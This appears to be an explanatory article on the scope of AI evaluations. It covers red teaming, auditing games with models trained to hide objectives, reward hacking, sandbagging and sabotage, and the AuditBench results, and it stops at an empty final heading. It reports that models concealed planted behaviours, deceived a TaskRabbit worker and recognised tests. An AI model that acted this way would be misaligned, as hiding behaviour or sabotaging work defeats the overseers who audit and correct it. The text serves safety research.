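# Scope of inquiry in AI evaluation, from open-ended search to tests against a standard

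## What scope of inquiry means in AI evaluation

AI evaluation is the practice of finding out how an AI system behaves and what effects it has, usually so that somebody can decide whether to release, buy, restrict or repair it. It includes activities as different as a company inviting strangers to provoke its chatbot and an auditor checking whether the company keeps the technical records that the law requires. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) define evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact. They point out that somebody always has to judge the measurement against an idea of what is good, fair or safe enough.

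An evaluation's scope of inquiry is the breadth of the question it is meant to answer. The question can be broad, such as "What could go wrong with this system?", or narrow, such as "Does it answer 95 per cent of these 500 items correctly?" *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit in Washington, sorts evaluations by scope because the usual terms had become unreliable. Policymakers and companies call for audits, impact assessments and red teaming, sometimes as if they meant the same thing, and often without saying what the exercise should achieve.

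### The four scopes

Bogen divides the range into four scopes, from broadest to narrowest: exploratory, structured, focused and specific. Bogen gives each a "theory of change", a reason to expect that this kind of work will lead somebody to act. The four scopes support different conclusions, and findings from one often lead to the question studied in another.

An exploratory assessment is an open-ended search for harms. Evaluators start from known risks but also look for others. They might interview the communities that a system will affect, or have testers try it without a script. This can reveal problems that nobody foresaw and lead an organisation to reconsider which of its known problems deserve money. Bogen recommends exploratory assessment for new and general-purpose technologies, whose later uses are hard to predict. It also suits fields where evaluators settled too early on standard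 methods that omit harms important to the people affected.

In a structured review, evaluators examine a system under every category of a taxonomy, an organised list of categories of harm or risk. The list may come from a human-rights declaration, a statute, a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a company's own earlier exploration. Using a shared list makes everyone attend to the same basic issues and lets organisations compare their approaches. According to Bogen, AI practitioners say that without a taxonomy they waste a great deal of time arguing about which topics to look at. The list does not fix the method, so two companies can work through identical categories and get quite different results.

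A focused evaluation investigates one harm in depth, using several methods. To study discrimination, for example, evaluators would measure disparities in the system's outputs, but they would also ask how human behaviour shaped the training data and what officials do with the system's recommendations when they have discretion to ignore them. Bogen also includes in this category comparisons of an organisation's practices with a procedural requirement, such as the risk-management duties in the EU AI Act. These comparisons fit oddly with the first kind of work because they don't investigate a harm, but in both cases the subject seems to be settled while the way of examining it remains fairly open.

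A specific test measures one defined quantity, or checks one defined requirement, against a stated standard. Evaluators often use a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule) together with a threshold (the measured value at which a decision changes). They use specific tests because a failing result can oblige a company to fix something, keep a product off the market, or give a regulator grounds for a case. Bogen concedes that a clear metric with known defects may do more for accountability than a disorganized collection of better analyses.

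A single example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a company is about to offer a general-purpose assistant for health questions. (The company is fictitious, and so are the figures.)

| Scope | Question asked | Material used | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory assessment | What could go wrong when people bring health questions to this assistant? | Unscripted conversations by patients, carers, nurses and interpreters; interviews with them afterwards | A list of problems with example conversations, some of them unexpected |
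| Structured review | How does the assistant fare in each category of our list of harms? | A list that includes wrong doses, missed emergencies, privacy leaks and worse advice in some languages; some testing under every heading | An entry for every category, including those where testers found nothing |
| Focused evaluation | When and why does the assistant miss medical emergencies, and what do people then do? | Test cases, a study with ordinary users, interviews with emergency staff, a look at the training data | An account of one harm: its causes, the people at risk, possible remedies |
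| Specific test | Does the assistant advise urgent care in at least 95 per cent of these 500 emergencies? | 500 written cases, with a scoring rule that physicians agreed beforehand | A percentage, and a pass or a fail |

Bogen describes scope as a continuous spectrum and the four names as a convenience. An evaluator who begins with missed emergencies in general can narrow the question to missed heart attacks, then to missed heart attacks in women, then to women's heart attacks as they appear in one set of written cases. Any choice of the step at which a focused evaluation became a specific test would be arbitrary. Procedural checks can be narrowed in the same way. Bogen classifies a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act as focused, but one item within it, whether the developer keeps sufficient technical records, as specific.

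### Scope and independence

Bogen treats scope of inquiry as separate from an evaluation's degree of independence. Independence depends on how much control the examined organisation has over which systems evaluators may look at, which questions they may ask, and whether anyone outside can read the findings. The two dimensions vary "somewhat independently", as Bogen puts it, though people often conflate them. For example, the maker of the health assistant can run the 500-case test in-house and keep the score private, while a patients' association can look for any kind of problem with the same assistant without asking the maker's permission.

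Two audits of hiring software had roughly the same scope but differed in independence. Both examined whether a company's claims about bias in its algorithms were accurate. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, then put the report behind a legal agreement. The report did not state how much influence HireVue had over how the findings were characterised. Academic researchers audited pymetrics and published their contract, audit protocol and budget. They were paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results, and their contract barred pymetrics from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the pymetrics audit for apparent conflicts of interest.

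An outside organisation's name on a report is therefore weak evidence that the evaluation was independent. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models in partnership with their developers, has cautioned that this work is not meaningful oversight. More independent evaluators do not always have better information, either. Those with no formal relationship to a developer usually have to wait until the product is public, and then they see only its outputs. A system can pass a statistical test for bias on its outputs and still rely on stereotypes that only someone with internal access would find. Insiders have that access, but Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

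### Red teaming at different scopes

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, to learn how it does so. Evaluators can use it at any scope. Bogen recommends looking for unforeseen harms with a broad mix of testers who are free to use the system in realistic situations. An organisation that wants to find out how well a safeguard works may do better with a few specialists who know what behaviour they are looking for and follow exact definitions and a protocol, so that they can estimate how often the safeguard fails. The organisers of a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference arranged the attacks around 21 predefined categories, which makes it a structured review. If the maker of the health assistant asked emergency doctors to spend a week trying to make it overlook a stroke, their work would be part of a focused evaluation.

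One exercise can mix scopes. OpenAI asked its red teamers for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to "carry out exploratory capability discovery" and also to stress-test its defences against risks it had already identified. Success at one of these tasks is little evidence of success at the other. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that "red-teaming" has acquired several meanings in AI evaluation and that this can cause misunderstanding. For Bogen, this means that a requirement that only says to red-team is often too vague to be useful, because it doesn't specify what question the exercise should answer.

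### Measurement terms

The narrower scopes depend on turning a worry into something countable. According to Weidinger and colleagues, evaluators select a target, such as a risk of harm, operationalise it by choosing something observable to stand for it, take the measurement, and judge the result. For the health assistant, the target might be missed emergencies. Evaluators might then measure the share of 500 written cases in which the assistant advises urgent care, and judge that share against the 95 per cent threshold.

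Most problems arise in the second step. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the criterion, the quality that the evaluator cares about, from the metric, the mathematical function that puts a number on it. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was suitable. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotyping that lacked construct validity because it checked which pairs of words a language model associated with each other, and some of the pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless. A model could therefore get a bad score for ordinary knowledge. The 500 emergency cases could also fail to measure what they are meant to. If physicians wrote them in full sentences with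 every symptom present, the test would measure how well the assistant recognises a textbook emergency, whereas a frightened user may mention the chest pain in the third message, after asking about indigestion.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a system's behaviour or ability. It matters because small changes in the wording of a prompt can considerably alter a language model's answer. A tester who asks only once may report that an assistant refuses to recommend dangerous doses, when rephrasing the request twenty times would have produced a recommendation. A result therefore describes a system under a certain amount of effort. Carro and colleagues count the tools the system had, the form of access, and the limits on queries or text among the conditions of an evaluation.

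Coverage is the share of the relevant harms, uses and conditions that an evaluation examined. A large number of evaluations does not guarantee broad coverage. Weidinger and colleagues collected the published safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. They found 83 on representation harms, in which systems misrepresent or demean social groups, and 60 of these dealt only with text. Several tests for discriminatory bias covered binary gender or skin colour but left out age, religion, nationality, disability and social class.

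### Earlier distinctions

Statisticians make a similar distinction between exploratory and confirmatory data analysis. Tukey (1980), in *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, compared exploratory analysis to detective work. A good detective finds many clues, some of them misleading, and useful exploratory tools likewise produce many indications, some of which later data will not support. Confirmatory analysis assesses how uncertain an indication is. Tukey reserved the term for work on data that nobody has explored yet. An earlier exploration, a theory, a practical purpose or a careful plan has generally fixed such an analysis in advance.

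The condition about unexplored data applies directly to AI evaluation. Suppose a tester chatting with the health assistant notices that it is dismissive of elderly users, then counts how often this happened in the same conversations. The resulting rate will probably be too high because those conversations suggested the question, so a fair estimate requires new ones.

Not every statistician accepts the contrast. *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that graphs (the usual exploratory tool) and p-values (the usual confirmatory one) belong together because both are ways of checking a model. This is a good objection to sorting by technique, but a weaker one to sorting by breadth of question, which already allows the same technique to be used for both broad and narrow questions.

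In AI, Weidinger and colleagues separated exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing, from directed evaluation, such as running a specific test. Bogen cites them and treats "directed" as another name for the focused scope, but the match is loose. Their steps for directed evaluation, from target to metric to measurement, fit a specific test at least as well as they fit the focused scope, so the term seems to cover both of Bogen's narrower scopes. The four-part scale distinguishes between studying one harm in depth and measuring it against a standard. The user study and the 500-case test in the table show how different these can be.

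### Other ways to classify evaluations

Other authors divide the field by what evaluators examine. CSET distinguishes evaluations of a model's outputs from contextual evaluations, which look at what people can do with the model. Weidinger and colleagues use three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Scope is independent of both schemes, because an evaluator can ask a broad or narrow question in any of these categories.

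Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) offer a more ambitious classification in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. They surveyed more than 125 papers and grouped them by goals, methods and research culture into six paradigms. A few papers belong to more than one.

| Paradigm | What evaluators do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Run standard tests in order to compare systems | 72 |
| Exploratory | Form a hypothesis about a system's behaviour and design tasks to isolate it | 18 |
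| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from patterns of responses, with methods from psychology | 15 |
| Evals | Probe for unsafe behaviour, often by red teaming | 13 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees about performance or safety, with methods from software verification | 10 |
| Real-world impact | Run trials with people who use the system | 4 |

The word "exploratory" is misleading here. Burden and colleagues use it for work such as the study of the "reversal curse", which tested whether language models that learn "A is B" also learn "B is A". Testing a narrow hypothesis like this is nearly the opposite of an open-ended search for harms.

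Scope separates evaluations that the paradigms group together. An open-ended search for unknown harms and a scripted measurement of how often one safeguard fails can both count as evals, since both are adversarial and concern safety. A reader who knows only the paradigm cannot tell whether the testers were free to report a problem outside the plan. The paradigms also exclude some of what Bogen includes, such as an audit of a company's record-keeping, because Burden and colleagues define evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society.

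Burden and colleagues' map includes some information that scope doesn't, such as whether evaluators report an average or a worst case and which discipline they come from. Over half of the papers they mapped are benchmarking, which mostly sits at the narrow end of Bogen's range, so published research may lean narrow. But they chose the papers for variety rather than at random, and they acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to published research, and they don't show what companies do in private.

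## Exploratory assessment of risks nobody has listed

In an exploratory assessment, searchers decide much of what to try next based on what the system has just done, so nobody can write out the whole procedure beforehand, but the work usually follows the same order. An organisation chooses the searchers and gives them access, sets a loose brief, lets them probe the system, checks and sorts what they report, and eventually ends the search.

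### How a search proceeds

People tend to look for failures that their training taught them to recognise, so the choice of searchers affects which failures are found. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad outputs from language models. Twenty described red teaming as a search through the vast space of possible prompts, which the interviewers associate with reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward. The other two came from language processing and treated red teaming as the detection of familiar kinds of bad content, such as hate speech. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 19 worked only with exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so their methods would miss a problem that builds up over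 a long conversation.

Even the interviewees who spoke of exploration often meant a limited kind. They judged a search by its attack success rate and by how much of the space of prompts it covered. Counting successful attacks requires first defining what counts as one, so such a search can try many different wordings while looking only for harms that have already been listed.

One remedy is a team with mixed expertise. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want technical staff to examine the model, policy experts to look for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field where the model is used to work out what would happen in practice. They cite research showing that most company employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps if they can afford to take part.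 Bogen recommends paying them, explaining the system in plain language, and providing transport, translation and childcare.

Searchers also need access. An ordinary user has only a chat window, but a developer can let searchers do more, such as look through the training data, set the first words of a reply, or examine the model's internal activity while it produces an answer.

The brief should cover what the system is for and which problems the organisation already knows about. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a team ask which of its own actions or omissions could make the system fail in real conditions. They would start before there is a system to test, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. This is much broader than looking for flaws in a finished model, which they think is most of what AI red teaming now involves.

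Suppose an interpreter then probes the health assistant from the earlier example. She writes on behalf of an elderly patient and receives a dose suited to a young adult. A scripted tester would note the error and move on to the next item, but she can investigate it. She asks again as the patient, then as a son writing for his father, then as a nurse. If the dose changes with the writer, the assistant may be mistaking the writer for the patient, a fault nobody had listed.

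Before anyone acts on an exploratory finding, somebody has to reproduce it in new conversations, using the exact wording and the same version of the system, and count both attempts and failures. This is difficult because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to judge which of five models were sandbagging, that is, deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. In one model's transcripts the team found several coding errors that looked deliberate. The evidence did not recur consistently in later runs, and the team called it "suspicious but not conclusive". The suspicion was sound, because that model was one of the two that were not benign, and the team would have lost this evidence if it had discarded every finding it couldn't reproduce at will.

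Searchers then group their findings, and the grouping affects what the organisation sees. Another tester may have reported that the health assistant congratulated a man on his pregnancy when he asked about his wife's. This report and the one about wrong doses seem unrelated when filed by topic, but grouping them by cause shows that they describe the same fault, which is more serious than either report suggested.

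Organisations cannot tell from the search itself when it is complete, so they use a budget or a rule of thumb to decide when to stop. The sandbagging team had 40 person-hours. Researchers who do interviews often stop at saturation, when further interviews add nothing new, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did after 22 interviews. But saturation depends on who takes part. After interviewing twenty engineers, a researcher may learn nothing new from twenty more but a good deal from one midwife. A stopping rule does not show how much a search missed, which has to be estimated separately.

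### Experts, workplaces and AI agents

Expert red teaming is the most familiar version of such a search. The name comes from war games in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the practice spread through intelligence and computer security before it reached AI. Experts know the consequences of acting on an answer, so a pharmacist can see that a plausible answer about two drugs is dangerous when a general tester would probably miss it. But experts usually work in an artificial setting, and if they only talk to the model, they learn little about what people do with its answers.

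Researchers can instead study a system where people use it. Bogen describes an early example from 2020, in which Sendak and colleagues, who were developers and social scientists, conducted an open-ended study of a hospital's adoption of an AI system. They found that nurses played an important role in interpreting the system's recommendations and communicating them to others. Nobody could have learned this by prompting the system, because the nurses' work began after it produced its output. Researchers can also draw on online communities. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees collected anonymous users' discussions of how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot as a record of red teaming by the public. Such studies show behaviour that no tester would have staged, but the system usually has to be in use already, and by then it may have hurt someone.

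The searcher can also be an AI system. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a freely available tool in which AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) hold conversations with a target model. Each conversation starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried it on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. The conversations brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Agents can hold many long conversations at once, which most of the human practitioners in the interviews did not attempt. But they also produce more text than people are willing to read, and the seed instructions can have the same gaps as any other brief.

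### Auditing games

Nobody can calculate what share of a real system's faults such searches find, because nobody knows the full list. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether a search can find it. The altered model serves as a positive control, which is a system known to have the failure.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposed such an exercise, called an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a known problem, and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues trained their model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking and to conceal it. Reward hacking means getting high scores from a training process without doing what the scores were supposed to encourage. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams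 are too few to give a reliable success rate, and no team can play the same game twice because it would already know the answer.

AI agents can play as often as researchers like, since each run starts afresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three agents. One, an investigator with chat, data analysis and tools for looking inside the model, solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When many copies worked in parallel and an outer process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Access was important here too, because the tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to winning.

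A different agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for worrying behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts. It also found at least one oddity in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, which Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The remaining agent had the narrower task of building a test for a behaviour from a description. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it.

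These figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic used the game both to develop the agent and to test it. One reader commented under the post that the agents had missed some of the more dangerous behaviours, including sabotaging research and faking solutions to programming tests.

In most of these exercises every model had something wrong with it, so a searcher who always reported a problem would have done well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included two benign versions of Claude, alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models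 were saboteurs.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the benign models. He was suspicious of one benign model because it had written a plainly false report, but he could not find a second clear example. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly one by one, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Averages are a poor way to group findings when the worst ones are rare, and the researcher caught both saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

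This was a fairly easy version of the problem because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. The result also comes from one person playing one game. Sandbagging has proved harder to find. In a trial with five models, Taylor and colleagues' team avoided false accusations, giving the three benign models 15, 15 and 30 per cent probabilities of sandbagging, but did not meet all the criteria for winning. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the wider results, black-box access (only to a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

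### AuditBench

Earlier studies relied on a handful of altered models, so nobody could say whether a tool worked in general or only on one target. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others need a particular trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests when users discuss policy.

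Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. They planted it through either example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Concealment training was necessary because the models often revealed the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers trained some models to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and trained others with a method called KTO, which also penalised replies that did.

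An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it stopped after writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) and made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour, a generous rule. The table gives the average success rate across all 56 models for some of the tools.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
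|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts for it | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that fixes the opening of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, and any one of these three tools without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
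| Chat, and transcripts from Petri with summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools worked without access to the model's internals. They were useful because the second model tried many different prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent, left to itself, never used it.

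Tools that read or alter internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. One tool detected internal features related to AI governance and regulation, and the agent then questioned the model about policy and exposed a bias against regulating AI. The agent found this bias in one run out of 16 with ordinary chat and in eight with the tool. But on models with the stronger concealment training, the same family of tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

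How a behaviour was trained in made an even larger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. On this hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool in the table ranks first because of its results on the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent depending on the concealment method. This is plausible, since a model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce some of them when it continues plain text. An evaluator who tested the tool only on such models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

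Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could bring out good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the evidence distracted the agent. Agents with access to Petri transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts. Sometimes agents misread the evidence, as when they mistook a planted behaviour, growing cheerfulness during a conversation, for flattery even though the summaries described it directly. Generating the right hypothesis was also harder than checking it. With the models that faked solutions to programming tests, a tool pointed to features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and did not discover the faking.

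A person might have done better in these cases, as the human auditor did with the saboteurs. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less help with their tools. The absolute rates will probably go out of date sooner than the finding that results vary so much with the target.

### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour is in some ways unrealistically easy to find. Researchers instil it through short, narrow extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal activity. A fault that arises from ordinary training may not leave such a concentrated trace. Searchers in an auditing game also know that a planted fault is likely to exist. In AuditBench every model has one, so the agent never has to consider that a model may have none.

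In other respects, planted behaviours can be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers have trained many of the target models to hide the planted behaviour, while many natural faults are easy to see. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding through ordinary conversation, because the models displayed them without special provocation. A model with a planted fault may also have natural ones. Llama has quirks of its own, and an agent that reports one gets no credit even if the report is true. The benign models in the sabotage game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

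Most of these games leave out one difficulty of testing a new model, which is that the model may recognize the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model with this ability, known as evaluation awareness, might behave well for as long as the search lasts. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to do this and leave it to future work.

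An auditing game may therefore overstate or understate how well a search would do on a natural fault, probably depending on the fault. The games are better suited to comparing tools and finding weak steps in a procedure, such as the summary that lost two saboteurs. They do not support a claim that auditors "find 42 per cent of hidden problems".

### The charge of anecdote

The most common complaint against exploratory work is that it produces anecdotes. Bogen reports that critics fault it for lacking sound sampling and experimental controls, and that without standard methods it is hard to judge whether a search was adequate. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute make this complaint at length about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some of the evidence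 for scheming comes from red teaming and casual reading of transcripts.

They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and observers took it as the invention of a phrase without working out how often a striking combination would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that apes could learn language, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

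Summerfield and colleagues see something similar in a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's testing, describes an attempt to hire a worker through the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The model pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much encouragement the model had.

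Summerfield and colleagues object to missing comparisons as well as missing counts. One study reported that models cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Summerfield and colleagues accept this claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because these might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they may simply be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline, because random variation alone will produce some lapses.

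One reply is that a single case can prove that something is possible. Researchers who had a model act as a stock trader found that it concealed its use of inside information. They called this result an existence proof and declined to say how likely such behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues quote this with approval and agree that examples help readers to judge a harm for themselves, but they ask that examples come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear account of the circumstances. An exploratory search can meet this modest demand. The TaskRabbit story is weak even as an existence proof, because nobody can check what it is supposed to prove.

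Auditing games partly answer the complaint about controls. Treutlein and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues mixed benign models with altered ones to see whether their searchers would wrongly flag a benign model. Neither team of searchers did, but the evidence is thin because one exercise had only two benign models and the other had three. Taylor and colleagues add that avoiding false positives was relatively easy in their trial, because the benign models had no odd behaviours that might have misled the team. The sabotage study gives the critics some support. When an AI grader looked for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, even the benign models scored above zero, so a researcher with no benign model for comparison could have reported that score as a sign of sabotage.

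These controls test the searchers, but a searcher with a good record can still misread a new model, so each finding needs its own comparison. Summerfield and colleagues give an example. Researchers sometimes tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and they treat wavering between the two as resistance to shutdown. They could create the same conflict in harmless terms by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the original result is better evidence of how it handles contradictory instructions than of self-preservation.

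Agents make it easy to repeat a search hundreds of times and report a percentage, but Treutlein and colleagues warn that their absolute scores have no meaning because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. The scores are useful only for comparing models tested on the same mix. Estimating a rate that holds outside the search requires a separate test.

### Who decides where to look

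Bogen raises a different problem, which better statistics would not fix. An organisation that sets its own loose brief has wide choice over which risks to examine, and it can avoid or play down those that reflect worst on its products. It may then cite the assessment to justify a release. The maker of the health assistant could invite weapons experts and privacy lawyers to search freely, publish everything they find, and never ask a nurse whether patients have stopped coming to the clinic. The searchers would all have worked honestly, but readers of the results would have trouble noticing the omission.

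Her main remedy is to bring in people the organisation does not control and give them some influence over what happens next. She recommends several rounds of consultation, commitments to act on what participants say even against the developer's immediate interests, and reports back to them on what has changed. She also suggests avoiding unnecessary non-disclosure agreements and corporate channels that filter findings. These measures take money and staff time, and a company that wants to avoid a topic has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

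Competitors can do some of the searching. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment evaluations on each other's public models and published what they found. Anthropic had worried that blind spots could develop when such work stays inside one company, and it said it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. A rival also has no motive to soften its findings. But each company chose which of its existing evaluations to run, and two firms that train similar products may overlook the same risks, including some that a patients' association might notice.

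Open tools let more people search for risks themselves. Anyone can run Petri on a publicly available model, and Anthropic has also released the prompts behind some of its auditing agents. But a tool reflects its maker's priorities. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri's standard seed instructions dealt largely with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and they attribute some of what Petri missed to this focus. Users can write their own seeds to investigate other subjects, and because the standard ones are public, critics can see which subjects they leave out.

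## Structured review against a taxonomy of harms

A company that has to work through a published list of harms will find it harder to leave out an awkward subject unnoticed than one that writes its own brief, because anyone can compare its report with the list and ask about a missing entry. Bogen argues that shared taxonomies strengthen criticism of developers who ignore a recognised risk. They also help a large group of reviewers divide up the work, but the reviewers have to accept somebody else's view of what the risks are and how they are divided.

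### Building the list

People compiling a taxonomy can draw on research, reports of past incidents and an organisation's own policies, as well as laws, declarations of rights and earlier exploration. Each of these sources has gaps. Researchers tend to study harms that they can measure, incident reports leave out harms that nobody complained about, and laws usually protect people who have already won a political argument. Bogen sees an advantage in basing a review on human-rights law, because expertise and hard bargaining went into it.

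The maker of the health assistant might draw harms for its taxonomy from data-protection law (privacy leaks), research (worse advice in some languages) and complaints (missed emergencies). It could also include the interpreter's discovery that the assistant mistook the writer for the patient.

Grouping the candidates is harder than collecting them. Confusing the writer with the patient can cause a wrong dose, so a list with both "wrong dose" and "mistakes the writer for the patient" would count some failures twice. Sorting by cause helps engineers fix failures, while sorting by consequence helps readers see what could happen to patients. The compilers have to choose one method or tell reviewers how to handle the overlap.

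Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how one group settled such questions. AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems. A working group that anyone could join, though mostly researchers and engineers did, agreed on 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
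- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate
- sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law

For each category, the group wrote down which replies are acceptable. A chatbot may describe violent crimes, for example, but a reply that enables, encourages or endorses one is a violation. Because a reply can fall under several categories, scorers only have to decide whether it breaks any rule.

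### Turning the list into a plan

Reviewers begin by marking which categories apply. MLCommons labels two of its categories, sexual content and specialised advice, "contextual", so an organisation may switch them off where they are irrelevant. Sexual content, for example, may be harmless in one product but unacceptable in one meant for children. However, the maker of the health assistant could also switch off specialised advice, the category that matters most to its users. Reviewers should therefore give a written reason for every category they exclude.

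They also have to divide their time and money. Equal shares are simple, but they treat every harm as equally important. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest taking into account how often each subject comes up in real use:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries on the subject

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm came up in 5 queries per 10,000 and hate in 14. Multiplying each category's frequency by its share of unrefused prompts gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference. This estimate assumes that real queries are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, and it ignores severity. Reviewers who relied on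 it alone would give far more attention to hate than to self-harm, although one bad reply about self-harm can lead to a death.

Each category then needs a method. Automated prompts may be enough to look for leaks of personal data. The reviewers would want cases written by physicians to test for missed emergencies, and they would have to talk to patients to find out whether the assistant's tone discourages them from seeking help.

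Finally, the reviewers record what they did under each heading, including the version of the system, the method, the number of attempts and the parts they skipped. Without this record, an empty box in a report could mean either "we found no privacy leaks in 40 English conversations" or "we did not look for privacy leaks". The record is often missing. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed came with an explicit statement of the risks they left out.

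### How the cells multiply

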